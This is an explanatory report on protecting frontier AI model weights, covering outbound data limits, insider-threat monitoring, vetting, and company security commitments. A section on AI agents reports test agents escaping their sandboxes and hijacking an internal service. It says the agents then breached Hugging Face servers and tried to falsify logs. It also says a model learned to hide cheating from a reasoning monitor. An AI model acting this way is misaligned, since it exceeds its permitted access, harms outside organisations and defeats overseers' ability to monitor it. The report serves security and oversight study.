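Anthropic presented the limits in 2025 as a step toward air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not given them matching physical security. It planned to put inference systems into isolated environments soon.

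It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could make an outbound limit more effective, because an intruder would find it harder to disguise stolen data as the model's answers.

Anthropic described the control as experimental, which suggests that it was uncommon in 2025, but this doesn't show what its competitors do now, since a company could limit outbound data without announcing it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocked internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them, and in October 2026 OpenAI took its frontier training offline. Those measures restrict where data can go, while an outbound limit restricts how much can go even to an approved destination.

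### What a slow link doesn't protect

An outbound limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, so developers have to protect them with compartments. At 127 kilobits per second, 100 megabytes of source code could leave in under two hours, and an encryption key in about two milliseconds.

Small models are also exposed. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to two bits per weight as in the example, could leave in 35 hours. The draft's requirement assumes that protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls. A small model trained for a dangerous specialty, such as designing pathogens, might therefore need an enclave that sends nothing out automatically.

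The limit lets through the model's normal answers, which can themselves be valuable. At 4,000 tokens per second, a year's output is about 126 billion tokens. A rival who obtained those answers could use them to train a model that imitates the original, a technique called distillation. The draft therefore counts outputs among the assets a company has to protect.

The limit doesn't apply to data on stolen disks, so the company has to encrypt its storage, control who can remove drives and destroy failed ones on site. An intruder could also steal an encrypted disk and send its key out over the slow link.

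### Training at several sites

A limit low enough to stop theft also stops distant sites from exchanging the data they need to train one model together. At 127 kilobits per second, exchanging one set of changes to a trillion-weight model, about two terabytes, would take four years. A link fast enough to do this every ten seconds could carry the whole example file in 2.5 seconds.

The draft requires encrypted drives for larger transfers, and these are much faster. Carrying two terabytes once a day averages about 185 megabits per second, nearly 1,500 times the 127-kilobit limit. The drives could therefore support occasional exchanges, but each site would have to train alone for a long time in between. At ten seconds per step, a site would complete 8,640 steps in a day, while the original DiLoCo tests typically used about 500 between exchanges.

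Moving drives between sites also takes time. If collecting, checking and delivering a drive took six hours of each day and the accelerators waited for it, the company would lose a quarter of its computing time. The sites could keep training while the drives traveled, but they would then have to combine changes that were already six hours old. More sites would also require more deliveries: if five sites each sent a drive to every other site daily, the company would need 20 deliveries a day.

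Every delivery is also an opportunity for theft. Two sites that each sent the other one drive a day would ship 200 drives during a 100-day run. If each drive held the complete weights, that would be 200 copies of the model. The company could encrypt each drive so that only the destination enclave could read it, but would still have to account for every drive and protect the keys.

Thiergart and colleagues leave this part of the draft open because they don't know whether encryptors can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. If encryptors can, a later version might allow fast connections between enclaves. An intruder at one site could then reach weights at the other without passing a slow link, so the two would need to be protected as a single enclave. If encryptors can't, the physical-media rule would severely restrict training across sites or rule it out. Thiergart and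 colleagues ask for evidence on how secure such links are and for training methods that could work with physical deliveries.

The draft also gives no figure for the limit, so a company can't yet calculate which exchanges would fit under it. This uncertainty matters because companies have to plan construction years ahead. A company that puts the whole training run in one facility avoids the problem, but it has to find enough land, electricity and cooling in one place.

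## Watching the network, its users and its AI agents

Limits on how much data can leave the network can't stop a thief who needs only a few pages of notes, and the thief may be an employee authorized to open them. Organizations therefore monitor network use for actions that are permitted but don't fit the person's work. AI agents now need similar supervision, and a laboratory may run far more agents than it has employees.

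### How the US government monitors its staff

An ordinary server log might show when an account opened a file. User activity monitoring links such events to a particular person and records much more of what that person does. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for US national security computers, requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the contents of emails and chats, and track a file after someone renames or moves it.

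Nobody could watch all this as it happens, so software looks for triggers, such as a user searching for subjects outside their job or copying an unusual number of files. It passes them to a small team of analysts, who check them against personnel records, security reports and foreign travel. A late-night search for files on a foreign missile may be routine for a missile analyst on the night shift, but it deserves a closer look if the user is a printer technician who resigned last week. Agencies restrict who can see the triggers, because an administrator who knew them could stay just below the threshold.

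Under the White House's *Executive Order 13587*, signed in October 2011, each agency that uses classified networks must appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of those networks, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on its own compliance. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) covers espionage, violence against the government or the country, and unauthorized disclosure. Agencies must analyze threat information centrally, monitor employees' use of classified networks and train staff to be aware of insider threats, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* (2012). The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program (InTP) Maturity Framework* (2018) goes further and calls for monitoring on every government device that cleared staff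 can use.

DCSA, the Defense Department agency that oversees contractors with clearances, has outlined similar duties for private firms, including monitoring their networks and having a senior official with a security clearance. An AI company has these duties only if it does classified work.

Monitoring shows what people do at work, while continuous vetting looks for changes in their lives outside it. The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021. Security staff can now learn of an arrest or a large unpaid debt soon after it happens, but the checks can't detect a grievance that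 someone has shared only with friends.

### Why administrators need a second person

Administrators can often read any file on a system and alter its logs, so monitoring alone is a weak defense against them. Under two-person control, one administrator requests permission for a task and another must approve it before the system grants the necessary rights. In a careful design, the rights expire when the task ends, and a record of the session goes to a server that neither person can change.

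The rule fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or is a partner in the theft. Suppose two of a company's 50 administrators are working together. They can approve each other every time if they choose their own approvers, but if software picks the approver at random, the chance of getting the partner is one in 49, or about 2%. Ten attempts would raise the chance of getting the partner at least once to 19%, but by then several other administrators would have seen the request.

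Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires dual authorization for critical operations involving the most sensitive models. It also divides staff into five sensitivity levels, with monitoring that increases from periodic checks at the lowest level to intensive supervision of work in compartmented systems at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and even they must work in pairs.

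### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave SIPRNet documents to WikiLeaks, could search far more of that network than her work required. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and no alarm stopped her. Her superiors had other warnings. She had overturned a table in a meeting with a supervisor in December 2009, and a sergeant had written memos about her emotional state, but she kept her access until she struck another soldier in May 2010. Investigators learned of the leak that month from Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had confided in online.

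The Defense Department responded by restricting removable media, and the White House issued the 2011 executive order. Before agencies had fully carried out the order, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took a large number of the agency's documents. Moving files was a normal part of his work. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that he had begun copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012, shortly after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute. The committee put the total at 1.5 million documents, though Snowden and his supporters dispute its account. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its newest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site because the network connection there was too slow. Newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, after he had left the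 country.

NSA then announced a two-person rule for system administrators and planned to eliminate about 90% of their roughly 1,000 positions by automating the work. The cuts look as important as the rule, because they would leave fewer administrators whose actions need a second person's approval. But in 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that NSA had neither effectively reduced the number of people with special access nor fully installed the technology to monitor them.

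Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard airman in Massachusetts, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS, the network for compartmented intelligence. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on classified information, and the following month supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. A colleague caught him doing so again in January 2023. He kept his access and continued posting secrets to a chat group on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April, after the documents had spread across the internet.

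The Air Force inspector general found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. Prompt reporting would probably have ended the leak months earlier. The unit also had no system for monitoring what people printed. In July 2023 a Defense Department review recommended closer accounting for Top Secret documents and a central office for insider threats. The Air Force announced in December that it had disciplined 15 people.

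Outsiders exposed all three leaks. More detailed logs might have helped against Snowden, but in the other two cases people had noticed a problem and given warnings, and nobody removed access in response. Logs were much more useful in 2017, when a news outlet showed the government a leaked NSA report. Investigators found that six people had printed it and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. They arrested her two days before the article appeared. The logs worked so well because investigators had a particular document to look for and few people had printed it.

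### What a company can monitor

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that formal insider-threat programs begin at ISL3, one of RAND's insight security levels. A company's logs of logins, opened files, printing and transfers already contain most of the data such a program needs. To find a thief before a leak becomes public, the company also needs to know roughly what normal behavior looks like.

A behavioral baseline is a statistical description of what a person usually does. If an engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 documents would stand out because it is five standard deviations above average. But if the engineer opened only three extra documents a day to copy them, the total would stay well within the normal range.

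Software can look for a slow theft by adding up the differences over time. After *n* days, the extra documents come to 3*n*, while the random variation in the total grows only as 10√*n* if the days are independent. The ratio between them is

3n ÷ 10√n = 0.3√n.

It reaches three standard deviations after 100 working days, when the engineer has already taken 300 documents. Starting a new project could produce the same increase, so an analyst would still have to find out what the documents were for.

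Data-loss prevention software checks files and messages leaving the company's network. It may recognize a confidentiality label, a passage from a protected document or a suspicious destination such as a private storage account, then record or block the transfer. It works poorly when someone rewrites the material, and it can't detect a photograph of the screen taken with a personal phone.

Canary traps, the altered copies that RAND proposes at ISL4, can identify individual employees as well as groups. If the wording can take either of two forms in 13 places, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible versions, enough to give each of 5,000 employees a different one. A leaked excerpt with only six of those places narrows the search to about 78 people (5,000 ÷ 2⁶), and the access logs may narrow it further. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker by sending staff emails with different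 patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Two employees who compared their copies could find such marks and remove them.

All of these measures collect information about innocent employees too, and the law limits how far a private company may go.

### The thefts at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer, working on software for the data centers where the company trains AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes many of the defenses above. Google logged employees' activity and certain transfers out of its network, and restricted sensitive information to people whose work involved it. It combined entry-badge records with login locations to alert security staff if an employee seemed to be in two places at once.

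According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, an average of about three a day. He spent almost five months of that period in China, where he joined investor meetings for a startup that had offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

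Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files from China on December 2, 2023. On December 8 he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. On December 29, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China.

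The earlier uploads were therefore in Google's records, but nobody had looked at them closely. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. This download came after the December 8 interview, so Google might have been able to act before he made this copy if it had searched his full history that day. Reviewing a person's earlier transfers whenever one transfer looks suspicious would add little work, because few employees make transfers that look suspicious.

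Trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips in one system, and a special network card. The seven categories of stolen secrets did not include model weights.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. Chhabria found that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

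On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, and the judge thought this did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

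Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup program MiraclePlus and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

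### The problem of false alarms

A company could try to catch someone like Ding earlier by making its monitoring more sensitive, but most of the additional alerts would concern innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has *N* accounts, of which *h* are hostile. Each month the monitoring flags a fraction *d* of the hostile accounts and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

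d × h ÷ [d × h + f × (N − h)].

If the company has 5,000 accounts, three of them hostile, and its monitoring flags 99% of hostile accounts and 1% of harmless ones each month, it gets about three real alerts and 50 false ones a month. Only 6% of those 53 alerts are real, even though the monitoring is right about 99% of accounts. If false alarms are random, a harmless employee has an 11% chance of causing at least one in a year, so about 570 innocent people would come under suspicion.

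The company could reduce false alarms with a stricter setting, but it would miss more hostile accounts. If the setting cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and detection to 60%, the monitoring would produce about seven alerts a month, of which 26% would be real. It would miss, on average, about one of the three hostile accounts each month.

A second, independent source of evidence helps more. Applying an equally accurate test to the original 53 alerts would leave about 3.4, of which 85% would be real. This is why government programs combine computer records with personnel and travel records. The benefit shrinks if the same harmless event, such as an employee moving to a new team, triggers both tests.

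The assumption of 99% detection is also optimistic, since Ding uploaded files for almost a year before Google noticed. A system with only a 10% chance of detecting such a theft each month would have a 28% chance of missing it for 12 months.

### When most of the users are AI agents

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a single security test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). If the company in the example added 50,000 well-behaved agents to its network, each with its own account and the same 1% false alarm rate, it would get about 553 alerts a month, of which only 0.5% would be real.

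Many agents run for only a few hours before new ones replace them. If 50,000 new agents started each day and the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 500 false alarms a day. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours, or a day's work for 31 people. The company would have to reduce the rate to one in 30,000 agents to return to about 50 false alarms a month.

Detection could be easier if many agents misbehaved together. If 1,200 of 50,000 agents misbehaved, and the monitoring again caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 71% of alerts would be real. But agents built on the same model may behave so similarly that a monitor that misses one also misses the other 1,199.

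A company can monitor and control AI agents in some ways that it can't with employees. It can record everything they do, read the reasoning they write out as they work, and stop thousands of them at once. It can also use another AI model to review the alerts, but it would need to test that model separately, because a model similar to the agents might make the same mistakes. If several agents share one login, the logs may not show which of them took an action. OpenAI's agents shared a login for software packages before July 2026.

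### How OpenAI missed its own agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test's tasks. The agents ran in separate environments that should have kept them from reaching each other or the internet. OpenAI had received several warnings by then, as the table shows. The table's July 16 entries come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and the rest come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

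| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not understand the significance of the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
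| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an overloaded internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and changed access; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

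Shutting down the service on July 5 also erased the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days. From July 11 to July 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name. By July 19 they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

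OpenAI recognized the attack 23 days after the June 27 alert and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. In June, the monitoring tool had correctly reported misconduct and staff had traced it to the right test, but they wrongly decided that the activity could continue. This mistake is likely in security tests because the agents are supposed to attack computers, so an analyst who sees an attack can easily assume it is part of the test.

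METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Willison reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 400 an hour, which is too many for a few people to read as they arrive.

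Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look like legitimate work. A company therefore has to send its logs to a separate system where agents can add entries but not change existing ones, just as it would to guard against a hostile administrator.

### What the laboratories changed

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to its other weights. It also restricted agents' internet access, which later led to the move to offline training, and devoted more computing power to monitoring the agents' reasoning. According to CyberScoop, staff now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work pauses automatically if nobody resolves it. The test on June 27 did not pause automatically, so someone had to decide to stop it.

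The automatic pause makes false alarms more disruptive. At the rate in the earlier example, 500 harmless agents a day would trigger it, and researchers would soon press for a higher threshold. A company could reduce the disruption by pausing only the flagged agent at first, then stopping the whole experiment if several agents showed the same behavior.

Thirty minutes may also be too slow for the worst cases. Willison notes that the agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. An alert early in that period would have left plenty of time to stop them, but one after they had taken control would have helped little.

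OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models normally have, to measure what the models could do without them. According to its technical report, the monitoring used in its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. CyberScoop reports that in later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models used the public ChatGPT service's instructions and software. A laboratory testing a model without these restrictions can still run the monitoring in the background without affecting the model's behavior.

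OpenAI also reviewed the agents' written reasoning after the incident and found that unauthorized communication and probing of the company's systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for the incident. Regular reviews during training might have revealed this weeks earlier. However, OpenAI had improved its monitor using lessons from the incident, so the results don't show how well the earlier version would have performed. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that a model penalized for writing down its plans to cheat could learn to hide them and keep cheating, so a laboratory needs to monitor actions as well as reasoning.

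According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Software that one model had published ran on 15 computers. The three months between the first test and the disclosure suggest that OpenAI was not the only company slow to detect breaches.

The OpenAI model that got past its internet restrictions on September 20 contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. It reached much less than the agents had in July, but OpenAI responded far more broadly than it had in June. This time it paused frontier training, whereas in June staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue.

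## What private developers do, and what needs a state

AI companies can copy many of the measures governments use to protect secrets, and some have begun to do so. In their published safety policies, companies describe what they intend to protect, but only some specify which attackers they expect to keep out.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic protects the weights of its most capable models under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary of the company's latest assessment of its models, ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop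 those attackers.

Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. That day, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. But Anthropic also limits outbound data, which RAND doesn't require until SL4.

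Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research, but it does not commit the company to reaching that level alone. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind and leave the field to less careful developers.

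Anthropic's models could reach the threshold at which it recommends SL4 before it finishes hardening its internal systems. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for the hardening is July 1, 2027. By then it aims to have made most of the improvements on a list that now includes physical security for its own data centers.

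OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, its highest risk level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company's safety commitments complained that the framework didn't discuss which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand. He also wanted transparent outside audits or published results from security tests.

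OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a chapter on security. OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as an account of how its practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to specify the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

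Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. Nevo points out that it planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The framework recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. In its own February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but did not specify a class of attacker. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker.

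Outsiders check little of this. About once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its policy's main procedures, but not whether its security works. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require an outside audit.

### How secure the companies seem from outside

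In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, and much has changed since. Her estimate roughly agrees with the SL3 estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, could make such estimates easier to check. It lists 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to defend against 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. With a common list, two auditors who disagreed about a laboratory's level could at least identify the controls they disagreed about. RAND thinks a company can introduce the controls gradually within six to 12 months. A company starting with none would have to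 add about five a week to finish in a year, but an established laboratory already has many of them.

The set doesn't cover the state operations that SL4 is meant to stop, and companies may find it hard even to keep their current level of security. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weight security to get harder as companies rent computing power from more providers, some less secure than others. Anthropic also expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes easier ways to misuse or copy its models.

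### Background checks without a government

A government investigator can interview an applicant's neighbors and consult police and intelligence records that no private employer can see. The applicant first completes a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and deliberately lying on it is a federal crime.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86" for AI companies, based on sources a private employer can lawfully use. Everyone would complete one, and the company would recheck them every 18 months at the lowest of its five sensitivity levels and every 13 months at the highest. The company would also interview people at the top two levels, along with their references.

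Staff have more obligations as their access increases. At the first two levels, they sign an ordinary nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At the third level they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they must also report travel. The fifth level, for people who look after the weights, adds restrictions that continue after they leave. At least one of these custodians must take part in every operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

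Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but doubt it is enough against the most capable states. A trained spy can prepare references and a clean financial record, and the company can't check them against secret intelligence.

Giving fewer people access can compensate for weaker checks. If one person in 2,000 is a spy or could be recruited by one, and vetting removes a fraction *v* of them, the chance that at least one remains among *n* people is

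1 − [1 − (1 − v) ÷ 2,000]ⁿ.

With 1,000 people and vetting that catches half, the chance is 22%. Vetting that caught 90% would reduce it to 5%, but so few companies could achieve this that shortening the list is more practical. With 50 people, the chance is only 1.2% even with the weaker vetting. These numbers are invented, and a state attacker would concentrate on the 50, but the comparison supports shortening the list before trying to perfect the vetting.

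The draft standard makes it hard to keep the list of fifth-level staff short, however, because staff below that level need an escort to reach any access point to the SL5 Network. If each escort could watch four people, a laboratory with 400 researchers at lower levels would need 100 escorts on duty. The laboratory could instead give most researchers the fifth and highest level, which the draft describes as a role for custodians of the weights. It could still keep a much shorter list of people allowed to perform operations on weights.

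Contractors are another weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic later found that many of those vendors couldn't reliably screen out even the less sophisticated threats it worries about. The contractors could chat with the models but not copy the weights. However, a company that relied on suppliers to vet its data center contractors could have the same problem.

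### Laws that limit screening and monitoring

Employment law gives companies less freedom to screen staff than a reader of the draft standard's questionnaire might expect. In California, employers generally have to make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal history, and can't use an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction. Background-check companies there usually can't report convictions more than seven years old. Illinois also restricts the use of arrests and requires a good reason to reject someone because of a conviction. By contrast, a government security office can reconsider someone's clearance because of the conduct behind an arrest, even if prosecutors later drop the charges.

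Both states also restrict employers' use of credit reports, with exceptions for certain jobs, including ones that involve trade secrets. A laboratory could therefore probably check the finances of the people who look after its weights, but not those of all its employees. Both states also generally prohibit employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts.

California law also limits how companies can monitor their staff. Recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it. Since 2023, large employers have had to tell staff what personal information they collect, and employees can ask to see much of it. A company can usually monitor its own laptops after giving notice, but if someone under investigation asked to see their data, the insider-threat team would have to respond without revealing the investigation.

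A laboratory might want to use fingerprints or face scans at secure doors, but Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting them. Workers can sue for $1,000 if a company negligently breaks the rule, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or intentionally. A company that scanned 500 workers without consent could owe between $500,000 and $2.5 million.

Some intelligence agencies also use polygraph tests, which US federal law bars most private employers from requiring. The tests' accuracy is disputed, so AI companies may not lose much by going without them, but agencies can at least use them to pressure applicants who are hiding something.

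Nevo proposes that federal agencies develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. He cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent. The private companies that run US nuclear plants must send workers' fingerprints to the FBI and arrange psychological assessments before giving them unescorted access. Congress could create a similar system for people who look after AI weights, without classifying their work or requiring a full clearance.

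### Staff who are not US citizens

Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance. In rare cases, agencies can give a foreigner limited access to information up to Secret if that person has skills that no available cleared citizen has. An AI company that required clearances for its whole research staff would therefore lose many of its researchers.

In *Security*, Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at frontier laboratories aren't US citizens, and that some of them are irreplaceable. She argued that laboratories should accept anyone who can pass a new vetting process designed for the industry, because they don't have time to build a staff of only US citizens. China also has a much larger pool of talent to draw on, so turning foreign researchers away could help the competitor the rules are meant to guard against.

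A private company can't hire only citizens unless a law or government contract requires it. Federal law generally protects permanent residents, refugees and others from rejection because of their citizenship. It also forbids discrimination by national origin, so a laboratory can't treat everyone from one country as a suspect.

Foreign staff pose particular problems. Their records may be in countries that won't cooperate with an American employer, and a government may threaten relatives who still live there. But the leakers Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all US citizens with clearances. A company would do better to look at each person's access and the pressure someone could put on them than at their nationality. It should also give threatened employees a safe way to ask for help, though it can't protect their relatives abroad, and even a government may be unable to.

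### Penalties, warnings and government equipment

The government can also threaten people who leak its secrets with long prison sentences. Jack Teixeira received 15 years in 2024 for posting classified documents on Discord, and Reality Winner received more than five years for leaking a single report. They were charged under a part of the Espionage Act that doesn't require prosecutors to prove the leaker intended to help a foreign government. Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions the judge overturned, received less than a year for stealing Google's trade secrets.

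The government can't simply classify a company's research to bring it under the tougher law. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts that information no matter who produces it.

Companies have to rely on nondisclosure agreements, civil suits and prosecutions for trade secret theft. California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. So the draft standard's restrictions on former weight custodians could forbid them to disclose secrets, but probably couldn't stop them from using their general experience at a rival laboratory.

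A state can also detect threats earlier. An intelligence agency might intercept a message about an engineer whom a foreign service wants to recruit, months before anything unusual appears on the company's network. A company can buy commercial threat reports and share information with competitors, but it mostly learns of attacks that someone has already detected.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and other fields. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, followed by better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports. Several authors work for companies that could benefit from the paper's recommendations on auditing and security testing. This conflict of interest matters much less for the top priority, which only a government can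 carry out.

Classified warnings are also hard to act on. If only one person at a laboratory has a security clearance and learns that an engineer is working for a foreign service, they may not be allowed to tell the manager who has to remove the engineer's access. Agencies can prepare a less detailed version for people without clearances, but this takes time, and the new version may leave out the evidence an employer needs to justify a dismissal.

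A company may also have to do without Type 1 encryptors. This is probably the least serious gap here, since a spy has much easier ways to get into a laboratory than breaking good commercial encryption.

### Who approves the facility

A government accreditor from outside the project can refuse to let a facility open. The draft SL5 standard gives this role to a company security officer, who may be competent and honest, but whose employer could lose billions of dollars if a six-month delay left its accelerators unused.

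Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every company should be able to stop misuse by the insiders with the highest access, including its chief executive. A security officer is badly placed to enforce this against a chief executive who can dismiss them.

Companies already use outside audits such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These audits can confirm that a company follows its stated procedures, but the company pays the auditor and helps define what the audit covers.

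A better private arrangement would let an outside body inspect the site, test its defenses and publish whether the site passed. Anthropic already requires the people who review its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. Their income and reputation also can't depend entirely on work for AI companies. The same rules would suit anyone who accredits a facility, but they would exclude some of the best-qualified security firms, whose main customers are AI laboratories.

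Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real insiders' logins. Companies would have to fix the most serious weaknesses quickly. Few private testers could match these attacks, but a company would have to let the government examine its most sensitive systems, and some of its staff and customers abroad might object.

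### Where governments do no better

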